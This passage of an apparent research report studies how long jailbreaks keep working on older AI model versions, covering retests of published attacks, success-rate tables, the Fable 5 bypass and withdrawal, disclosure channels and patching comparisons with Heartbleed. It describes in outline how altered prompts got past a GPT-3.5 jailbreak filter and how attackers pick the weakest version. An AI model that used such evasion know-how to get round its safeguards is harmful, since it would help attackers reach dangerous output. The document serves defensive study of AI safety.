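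Developers have the figures needed to measure each version's share of use. Anthropic lets each customer export its own use by model, and Google Cloud can log which model handled each request. But their lifecycle pages don't give total use by version, so readers can't calculate the 16 vulnerable versions' share of use from those pages alone.

There are signs that many people keep using old versions. On 18 September 2026, fifteen months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, Google limited its 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It said that it needed enough capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows" as well as new applications. On OpenAI's forum, customers objected to losing fine-tuned models they had spent a long time adjusting. One user wanted to keep an old text-to-speech snapshot because the newer one reportedly failed to follow instructions. People who complain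 on a forum are not a representative sample, but the same reasons would keep a business on an old version until it is retired.

### What a pinned version guarantees

Overhang also depends on whether a pinned version stays the same. Like Anthropic, Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model stay fixed. Microsoft's promise excludes preview versions, whose weights may change. It also says that security patches to the software that runs the model don't affect the outputs. On the Gemini API, a fixed name now guarantees a particular model only until Google decides to reroute that name.

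Providers can still make service-level fixes. Microsoft's lifecycle policy doesn't cover content filters, and Anthropic leaves itself free to change its classifiers. Account controls can improve too. A label that resellers can attach to each Gemini request to identify the end user anonymously became generally available on Google Cloud in November 2026. It lets Google act against one person who breaks the rules without penalising the reseller's other customers.

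The calendar for 2027 describes the worst case, in which the jailbreak works on all 16 dated versions and nobody fixes it outside the weights. If it worked only on the five oldest, exposure on Anthropic's API could end on 28 May. Retirement dates can't show which versions a given jailbreak works on, so somebody has to rerun it on each version to find out.

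## Experiments: old jailbreaks rerun on later versions

An old jailbreak may work unchanged on a newer version, work only when altered because the fix was incomplete, or not work at all. Strictly, only the first case is carry-over (k). Many retests don't clearly separate carry-over from an incomplete fix, because they rerun a published method rather than a published prompt, and many methods generate new prompts for each target model.

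### A public jailbreak that outlived its version

The plainest case of the same prompt working on a later model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In *Security Stress Test*, written for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro model through the company's own API. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried an unmodified jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2. It worked on 100% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

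The team also developed two attacks of its own. These and the old attack each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain. The old attack took an attacker the least time, about 15 minutes, compared with 45 and 150 minutes for the new ones. The attacks barely reduced the model's performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

In the model, V4-Pro had a weakness of 1 to this prompt. Overlapping versions can't explain that, because a customer who moved to V4-Pro on the day of its release was as exposed as one who stayed on V3.2. DeepSeek could have blocked the prompt on its own servers for both versions, but in May 2026 it evidently had not. The delay looks more like a failure to respond than a wait for old versions to retire. One strong jailbreak can't show what share of old jailbreaks survives an upgrade.

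### Surveys of many published attacks

*JailMeter* covers more attacks. It combines 60 harmful questions with 11 published methods to make 660 attack prompts, and tests the methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. Attack success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within the same family. However, some low rates had nothing to do with safety, because small models often couldn't follow the more complicated prompts and their muddled answers counted as failed attacks. Newer models tend to follow instructions better, so their willingness to refuse may have improved by more than the success rates suggest.

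Two other surveys give average attack success rates for individual models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from their original papers, then ran all 30 on ten models with the same requests and judge. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models. The table shows some of these averages.

| Model | Year | 30 attacks (Fang and colleagues) | 13 attacks (Xu and colleagues) |
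|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 78.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 74.5% | |
| o1-mini | 2024 | | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 29.5% | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 9.1% | |

GPT-5.1's average is about 40% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI released several other models between the two, so the typical carry-over from one version to the next was presumably higher than 40%. But the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because for 19 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues were trying to reproduce a result published on GPT-4o itself. Researchers publish attacks that work on the models they have, so attacks developed on GPT-4o should do well there even if later models are no safer.

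Success rates also varied widely around these averages. Six of the 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but one succeeded 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B stopped half of the attacks completely, but another succeeded 82% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that an attack published in 2023 worked 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost as often as on GPT-3.5 (83%). An attacker who can try every published method can use the most effective one, so the highest success rate matters more than the average.

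Alibaba's Qwen models show that a later release can be easier to jailbreak. Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-235B both date from 2025, and the average attack success rate was 35.1% on Qwen2.5-Max and 61.8% on the newer Qwen3-235B. One attack's success rate rose from 0% to 95%. The models differ in more than age, since Alibaba sells Qwen2.5-Max only through an API and lets anyone download Qwen3-235B.

Success rates might also have fallen because newer models memorised the test requests. Xu and colleagues took their harmful requests from a well-known public collection released in early 2024, which later models could have seen in training. They ran two further experiments to check this and concluded that exposure to the collection could not explain all of the improvement.

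### Ready-made prompts and adaptive methods

Anthropic's models allow a more direct comparison between old prompts and new variants. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and, some months later, Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

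| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ready-made templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One newly written prompt per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting, guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The templates succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each. Anthropic seems to have nearly eliminated this kind of carry-over. The other two methods had also been public for two years or more, but they still worked because they produce prompts that are new to the model. Most of the jailbreaks that still worked on these versions were therefore variants.

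Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. Across the two methods that Franco ran on all three models, attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Part of the increase may come from the attacker model, because Franco used a different one for Fable 5.1 and did not rerun Fable 5 with it. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

Fable 5 also gave no answer at all to 44% of the attack prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, repeated rewriting worked at similar rates on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Fable 5.1 (12.1%), but the gap for single prompts remained wide, at 0.7% and 9.5%. Fable 5.1 therefore seems to have become weaker against single prompts, while much of its apparent decline against repeated rewriting comes from answering more often.

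Each of the three versions was the weakest on some subjects. Requests for help exploiting software flaws succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Requests involving psychological manipulation succeeded most often on Fable 5.1, at 45.6%, and those involving misinformation on Fable 5, at 21.7%. All three versions were on sale in December 2026, so an attacker could have picked a different one for each purpose. The simple model leaves out this added exposure from overlap. The weakest version need not be the oldest, so retiring Opus 4.8 would remove only some of an attacker's best options. Franco did not model the filters and monitoring that a developer may add in production, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

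### How a fix reached users of GPT-3.5

The most detailed retest of unchanged prompts within one model family is also one of the oldest. In 2023, researchers collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, sorted them into groups, and took five from each of the 11 largest groups, all of which had appeared by August 2023. They then ran these 55 prompts on three snapshots of GPT-3.5.

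| Snapshot | Harmful requests without a jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Carry-over was 98% from March to June but only 15% from June to November. A single k would describe this history badly, because most of the weakness disappeared at the November release.

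Without a jailbreak, the model still answered about 41% of the harmful requests, so OpenAI had not made it stricter in general. Adding one of the old prompts now made an answer less likely. The November snapshot even refused simple arithmetic when one was attached. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

As expected, such a safeguard was easy to get around by changing the text. Small alterations raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the attacker usually needed fewer than ten altered copies to beat the original's rate. By the strict definition, little had carried over from June to November, but an attacker willing to edit the prompt was not much worse off.

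The fix took months to reach many users. OpenAI's alias for GPT-3.5 pointed to the June snapshot until 16 February 2024, about three months after the more resistant November snapshot appeared. Customers who had pinned the June snapshot could keep using it until OpenAI shut it down in September 2024, ten months after the fix. This delay is the kind of overhang the model describes, at least for people using the original prompts.

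*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested a set of jailbreak methods every two weeks on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aliases. When the GPT-3.5 alias switched to a January 2024 snapshot in February, success rates fell for every method but one. Prompts written by people largely stopped working, while three automated methods that generate new prompts held fairly steady. The GPT-4 alias stayed on its June 2023 snapshot throughout, and its results hardly changed.

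This is close to a natural experiment. The researchers kept their methods and judge the same, and the sharp fall came when the version changed. A new filter in front of both models should also have lowered the GPT-4 results on that date. This supports the prediction that a pinned version stays about as vulnerable as it was, and that exposure falls when users move off it. Small fluctuations continued after the switch, and the researchers suspected further unannounced updates.

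Users of the alias didn't get the most resistant version, however. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared the June, November and January snapshots and found that the November one, which the alias had skipped, resisted jailbreaks best. For GPT-4, the January 2024 version did best against all three attack methods in the study, but its April successor did worst of the four versions against one of them. Successive versions of GPT-4o did improve. Because these methods adapt their prompts to each target, the comparison measures resistance to variants, not whether fixed prompts still work.

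The same study suggests why a customer might have avoided the November snapshot. On one test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, it scored 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the June snapshot and 74.2% for the January one. Its answers often didn't follow the required format, and a company's software would have treated them as errors. Liu and colleagues suspect the new safety measures may have caused the drop. If so, the fix gave customers a reason to stay on the vulnerable version, and overhang would have lasted longer than expected from the quality of the fix alone.

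Attackers were updating their prompts at the same time. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) followed successive editions of one well-known prompt. The older editions had become less successful, and its researchers attributed this to OpenAI blocking them, but the newest worked in all 200 attempts. Of the user accounts that posted the prompts collected in 2023, 28 had curated jailbreaks for more than 100 days. If somebody is still revising a prompt, the date it was first published is a poor guide to how long the danger lasts.

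### Judges, filters and missing versions

The choice of judge also affects retests. To compare judging methods, the JailMeter team collected 330 answers that contained no explicit refusal and had people label them. The percentages in the paper imply that people counted 73 of the answers as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakRadar's method, rerun with a different judge model, would have counted about 305, because it tends to accept any cooperative answer, even one that doesn't supply what the attacker wanted. JailMeter matched the human labels 97% of the time.

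Under this stricter scoring, the success rates of some published methods fell well below those their inventors had reported. The gap was largest for methods that rephrase or split up a harmful request, because the model often answered a different and less harmful question. Lenient judging may therefore exaggerate how well variants work on newer versions, but it is less of a problem for the timing of the February 2024 drop, since JailbreakRadar used the same judge before and after. Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that the same judge may make more mistakes on one attack's answers than on another's, and can even rank two attacks in the wrong order.

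Repeated tries can make a fixed version look vulnerable. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, and its mistakes are independent. On a version where the jailbreak never works, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who treated one success in 50 tries as proof that the jailbreak still works would wrongly report substantial carry-over.

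Comparing results from different studies is even riskier. The averages for GPT-3.5 in the two 2026 surveys are almost 20 points apart because the researchers used different attacks, requests and judges. Even a single benchmark can change between editions. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that methodological choices could influence results in earlier versions of their benchmark, which made it hard to separate changes in a system's robustness from changes in the test.

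Filters make it harder to tell whether a fix is in the model itself. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that a new attack worked much less well on GPT-5.6 Sol after its inventors had disclosed it, but still sometimes succeeded. It also reports that OpenAI's API filters blocked two older attacks before they reached the model. Someone who looked only at success rates could have credited the newer model's training with stopping those two. To find out whether the training made a difference, researchers would need to run the same prompts on an older version on the same day.

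None of these studies tests every version that a developer had on sale at one time. Fang and colleagues skip the versions between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the GPT-3.5 tests cover only three snapshots. With these gaps, the studies can show that a weakness disappeared between two releases, but not exactly when, or how many customers were still using a vulnerable version.

Which jailbreaks people choose also matters. Surveys usually give every method equal weight, although a few prompts may account for most attempts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which tests how well detectors cope with new jailbreaks, uses votes on a jailbreak-sharing site to simulate two kinds of user during 2023: novices, who pick prompts that are already popular, and experienced users, who pick those gaining votes fastest. A retest weighted this way could give quite different results for the two groups. Novices would be more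 likely to use old prompts that the newest version already refuses, so they would depend more on older versions staying in service.

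## Case reports: from the report of a jailbreak to its fix

We need dated cases to establish how long a developer knew about a jailbreak and whether it could have acted sooner, because retests can show only that the jailbreak stopped working between two releases. The best documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after release and brought back 19 days later.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

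Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few cybersecurity partners. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, which he did the same day.

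On 12 June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant the same day but kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

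Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July.

Anthropic had given no date for the cloud platforms, but some restored the model just as quickly. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer got an answer from the model at 15:50 Japanese time on 1 July, before 3 a.m. in Washington. Another of Bedrock's interfaces still didn't recognise the model's name. GitHub also announced the model's return to Copilot on 1 July, in a post on X that traeai (2026) reproduced. The dates for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry are less clear. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's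 Return and Fallout* says the model returned to both soon after 1 July, but Google Cloud's release notes record only its launch.

The bypass therefore worked on the public model for a little over three days, from release to withdrawal. The repair took up to 18 more days, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 during that time. Some of that time was spent on negotiation, so 18 days is an upper limit on how long Anthropic needed to build the classifier.

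AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest date the model could leave Bedrock. If Anthropic had put the fix only into a later version and kept Fable 5 on sale until that date, the bypass would have worked for another 362 days. The withdrawal was an unscheduled reset that removed almost all of the overhang the retirement schedule would have allowed.

### One name, two levels of protection

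Fable 5 came back under the same name and with the same underlying model. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of Vercel, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, that only the safety classifiers had changed. This was a service-level fix to an existing version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* called it "a new version of Fable 5", which is understandable because it behaved differently. Someone who tried Amazon's technique on 11 June and again on 1 July would have seen it nearly stop working, even though the model was the same.

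According to Anthropic's own measurement, the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help someone carry out an attack. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

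Some users complained about the extra false alarms in coding and said the model had got worse. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more precise. By August it had already loosened protection, as well as tightened it, without changing the model's name. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an update that cut biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. There is no sign that this reopened an old jailbreak, but a looser classifier could do so. A retest on a pinned version therefore needs a date as well as a version name.

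When the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Vercel's customers can list further models to try in turn. Requests that the newest safeguard blocks therefore go to an older version, which is safe only if that version can do less harm with them or has adequate safeguards of its own.

Another of Fable 5's safeguards doesn't extend to older versions, at least on Copilot. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. GitHub told its customers that Anthropic retained nothing from any other Claude model in Copilot. Retention is a service-level measure, so Anthropic could in principle apply it to every version at once. But that would reduce privacy, and customers who had chosen a model because their data wouldn't be retained would presumably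 object.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and relatively old Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. Anthropic considered the behaviour routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked only because the company had set them to be unusually cautious.

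If that is right, the withdrawal hardly changed what an attacker could do. Anthropic withdrew its newest version but kept selling several older ones that would do the same work without a jailbreak. In Taylor's model, by contrast, the oldest contract always expires first. The case also shows a limit of weakest-version exposure, which measures whether a jailbreak works but not whether anyone needs one.

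Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She is an experienced outsider, though Anthropic chose to show her the report. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the problem serious but easy to resolve. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, which makes its position harder to assess.

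The jailbreak may also have been more the trigger for the order than its underlying cause. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting in the *Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to its restricted Mythos model than the government had approved. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Given this mistrust, the speed of the withdrawal is weak evidence of how governments or developers would treat a similar jailbreak at another company.

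The case also doesn't show what happens after publication. Amazon took its finding to Anthropic and the government, and Anthropic outlined the technique only after switching the model off, so attackers never had a published text to copy while Fable 5 was unprotected. Someone made a separate jailbreak claim within days of the launch, but Anthropic disputed it, as Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported.

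### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's total score on four questions determines its level.

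| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Available tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| On how many targets or tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| How much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or one or two tries |
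| How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

A score of zero on the first question ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if one output is dangerous enough by itself or if the jailbreak makes another unfixed jailbreak worse.

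By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, so it would presumably be rated CJS-0. Yet it led to a worldwide withdrawal within days. The government's own judgment of the technique's severity determined that timing.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Likewise, a jailbreak on a two-year-old model may work as well as ever, but its score falls as freely available tools catch up. A developer following the scale would have less and less reason to withdraw the version early, and would tend to keep it available until its normal retirement date.

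Publication raises the score on the fourth question. The same jailbreak might therefore warrant a fast fix just after publication but only a routine one a year later, when weaker models can do the same things without it.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. The bar for this class is very high. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The company has announced no deadlines for the less severe classes. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

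Even so, a developer that kept this promise would contradict the prediction that timing doesn't depend on severity, and would behave much like a firm with state-dependent pricing. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it gives no guidance on a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons.

### Getting a report to the developer

A developer can respond to a jailbreak's severity only after someone there has read the report, just as firms in sticky-information models react only to news they have heard.

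Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several large developers before release, and he knows people at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for the fix and don't guarantee that they will act. People without contacts have fewer options. Google's app offers a thumbs-down button, but users get no acknowledgement and can't describe the method that produced a harmful answer.

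SpaceXAI excludes problems with its models from its bounty programme and directs them to a safety address. Barton-Cooper's report to that address included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. The company had, however, fixed the Whisper Leak flaw within about two months of hearing about it. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that the company had a working process for ordinary security flaws but not for jailbreaks.

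Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also stay silent because they fear being sued. A company that records a warning about its model creates a document that a victim's lawyers could use to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't have direct evidence that this fear stopped any developer from answering.

The confidentiality agreements cause a different delay. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved ones without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether participants may tell a competitor that a jailbreak also works on its model. One developer could therefore fix the problem in a day while another didn't know it existed.

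After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The programme pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers who break an older Claude version that is still on sale have no equivalent channel, even though customers on that version may be the last to receive any fix.

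Two wider studies support the complaint about channels. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight passed information on to other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

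Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. When several versions are in service, a developer that receives a report about "Claude" might try the prompt on the newest version, see it fail and close the case while an older version is still vulnerable.

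The team also built a tool that prepares one report for every organisation concerned. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms. They add that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. The tool was still a demonstration when they released it on 1 July 2026, and only a few organisations received reports through it.

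The second study, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), covered far more companies. It found that 64% of 264 AI vendors had some channel for disclosing vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised vulnerabilities specific to AI. That category includes data poisoning and model theft, so the share of vendors that welcome jailbreak reports could be smaller still. Even a company that lists AI flaws may exclude jailbreaks. Google's programme, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it directs reports of content violations elsewhere.

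Piao and colleagues also compared vendors' policies with 1,130 recorded AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, but the policies focused on technical flaws further upstream. Reporting channels are therefore weakest for the kind of problem that jailbreaks usually cause.

### Recorded times

Few cases have both a starting date and a date for the response. The table compares the Fable 5 case with three others, including Whisper Leak, which isn't a jailbreak.

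| Flaw | Known since | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bypass | Private report, 9–11 June 2026 | Withdrawal on 12 June, return with a new classifier on 1 July | 1 to 3 days to withdraw, about 3 weeks to repair |
| Whisper Leak | Private reports, June 2025 | OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September, Microsoft in October | About 2 to 4 months |
| 55 prompts against GPT-3.5 | Public by August 2023 | More resistant snapshot in November 2023 | At least 2 months, and up to 10 more for customers on the June snapshot |
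| Universal jailbreak of SpaceXAI's model | Private report, October 2025 | Automated reply | No known fix date |

Only the GPT-3.5 case follows the pattern of staggered contracts. Anthropic and the providers that fixed Whisper Leak made their changes outside the model weights, so the differences among them reflect how urgently each company acted. In the SpaceXAI case, the delay came before any fix that overlapping versions could have held up.

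The periods aren't strictly comparable, because a private report gives the developer a head start that publication doesn't. Four cases are also too few to establish a typical time. But they show that a developer with a strong enough reason can protect or withdraw a version within days or weeks, much less than a year-long commitment.

### Which cases become public

Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to act quickly on Fable 5. The person who raised the alarm ran one of the world's largest companies and could speak to the Treasury secretary the same day. Violating the order could bring civil and criminal penalties. The model was only three days old, so few businesses could have built much software around it, and Copilot's users still had other Claude models to choose from. Withdrawing a version that customers had relied on for a year would have broken far more software. Anthropic argued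 that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", so developers are unlikely to make such withdrawals often.

Researchers whose reports go unanswered have a reason to complain publicly, while those whose reports lead to a quick fix may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Developers can also choose which fixes to announce. The public record is therefore likely to overrepresent dramatic fixes and ignored reports, and to miss many ordinary fixes.

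The missing cases include those where overlapping versions would matter most. If somebody posts a moderately harmful jailbreak for a year-old model, the developer may train its next version to refuse it and leave the old one unfixed until it is retired. Nobody issues an order, no journalist writes about it, and the developer has no reason to publish a date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports and publish how long each model took to fix. If it recorded those times for every version in service, researchers could see whether customers on old versions wait longer for fixes.

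## Comparison: software and open-weight models that users must update themselves

AI developers don't publish how long customers on each model version wait for a fix, but security researchers have measured such waits in ordinary software for more than twenty years. When somebody discloses a flaw in a program, the developer usually releases a corrected version, which users then have to install. Researchers can plot the share of machines still vulnerable on each later day as a survival curve, which shows how quickly people update when no retirement date forces them to.

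### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in its software, which many websites use to encrypt connections. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask for it back. The server filled the rest of its reply with data from its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The project released a fix the same day.

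In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a new 1% sample of public internet addresses. They sent a malformed request that only vulnerable servers answered. They estimate that 24% to 55% of the popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Two days after disclosure the figure was 11.5%, so at least half of the affected sites had already acted. By 4 June it was 3.1%, with most of that decline in the first two weeks and very little after 26 April.

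Server patching slowed in the same way. Constantin (2014), in *Despite patching efforts 300K servers are still vulnerable to Heartbleed*, reported that owners fixed almost 300,000 servers in the first month but only about 9,000 in the most recent one. Those figures are roughly half of the vulnerable servers in the first month and about 3% of those remaining in the later one.

How quickly servers were fixed depended heavily on the owner's size and attention. All of the 500 most popular sites were safe within 48 hours. Across the internet, ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable servers, and most belonged to hosting companies. When a few of these networks updated their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day.

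Some owners didn't know their servers were vulnerable. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began notifying the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, in two waves so that the second group could serve as a control. Operators who had been notified patched 47% more often than those who had not yet been. Part of the tail of unpatched servers therefore fits the sticky-information models.

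### Desktop programs and forgotten copies

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied flaws more ordinary than Heartbleed. They tracked 1,593 of them in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Adobe Reader and Word, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers with Symantec's security software. Developers rarely caused long delays, since 77% of the flaws began to receive patches within a week before or after disclosure. Users took much longer to install them. Updates that reached half of the vulnerable computers typically took 45 days to do so, and only about a quarter of updates reached 95% within the study period.

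Chrome, which updates itself silently, was the fastest of the ten. Half of its vulnerable copies had a fix within 15 days, but it took 246 days to reach 90% and 447 to reach 95%. If every copy had the same constant chance of updating each day, it would have reached 90% after 50 days and 95% after 65.

An earlier study found that 97% of active Chrome browsers moved to a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to what each study counted. The earlier study counted browsers that people were using to visit Google's sites, while theirs included installed copies that people rarely opened. Average exposure and weakest-version exposure differ in the same way, because a forgotten copy adds almost nothing to use but an attacker may still be able to reach it.

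Nappa and colleagues found that half of the computers in their data had Adobe's Flash software both as a browser plug-in and inside another Adobe product, Air. If the plug-in was up to date but Air was not, an attacker could still exploit the flaw by sending a video file that opened in Air. A computer can also become vulnerable again after its owner has fixed it, for example when a printer driver installs an old version of Adobe Reader so the user can read the manual.

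### Known-exploited flaws in 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to be using. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample includes more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

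The security company Qualys supplied data for Verizon's report and published a longer analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The analysis counts each flaw on each machine separately, which gives 527 million records for the year to October 2025. The daily rates in the last column follow from the survival figures.

| Days since the flaw entered the catalogue | Share still open | Average share of open cases closed per day since the previous row |
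|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | |
| 7 | 68.1% | 3.2% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 3.1% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| 364 | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Qualys's customers eventually closed 91% of these cases, while Verizon's figure is only 26%. The two probably differ because Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it everywhere. If a company repairs 99 of its 100 machines, it has closed 99% of its cases, but by Verizon's measure the flaw is still unfixed. Verizon's measure is more relevant to an attacker looking for one way in.

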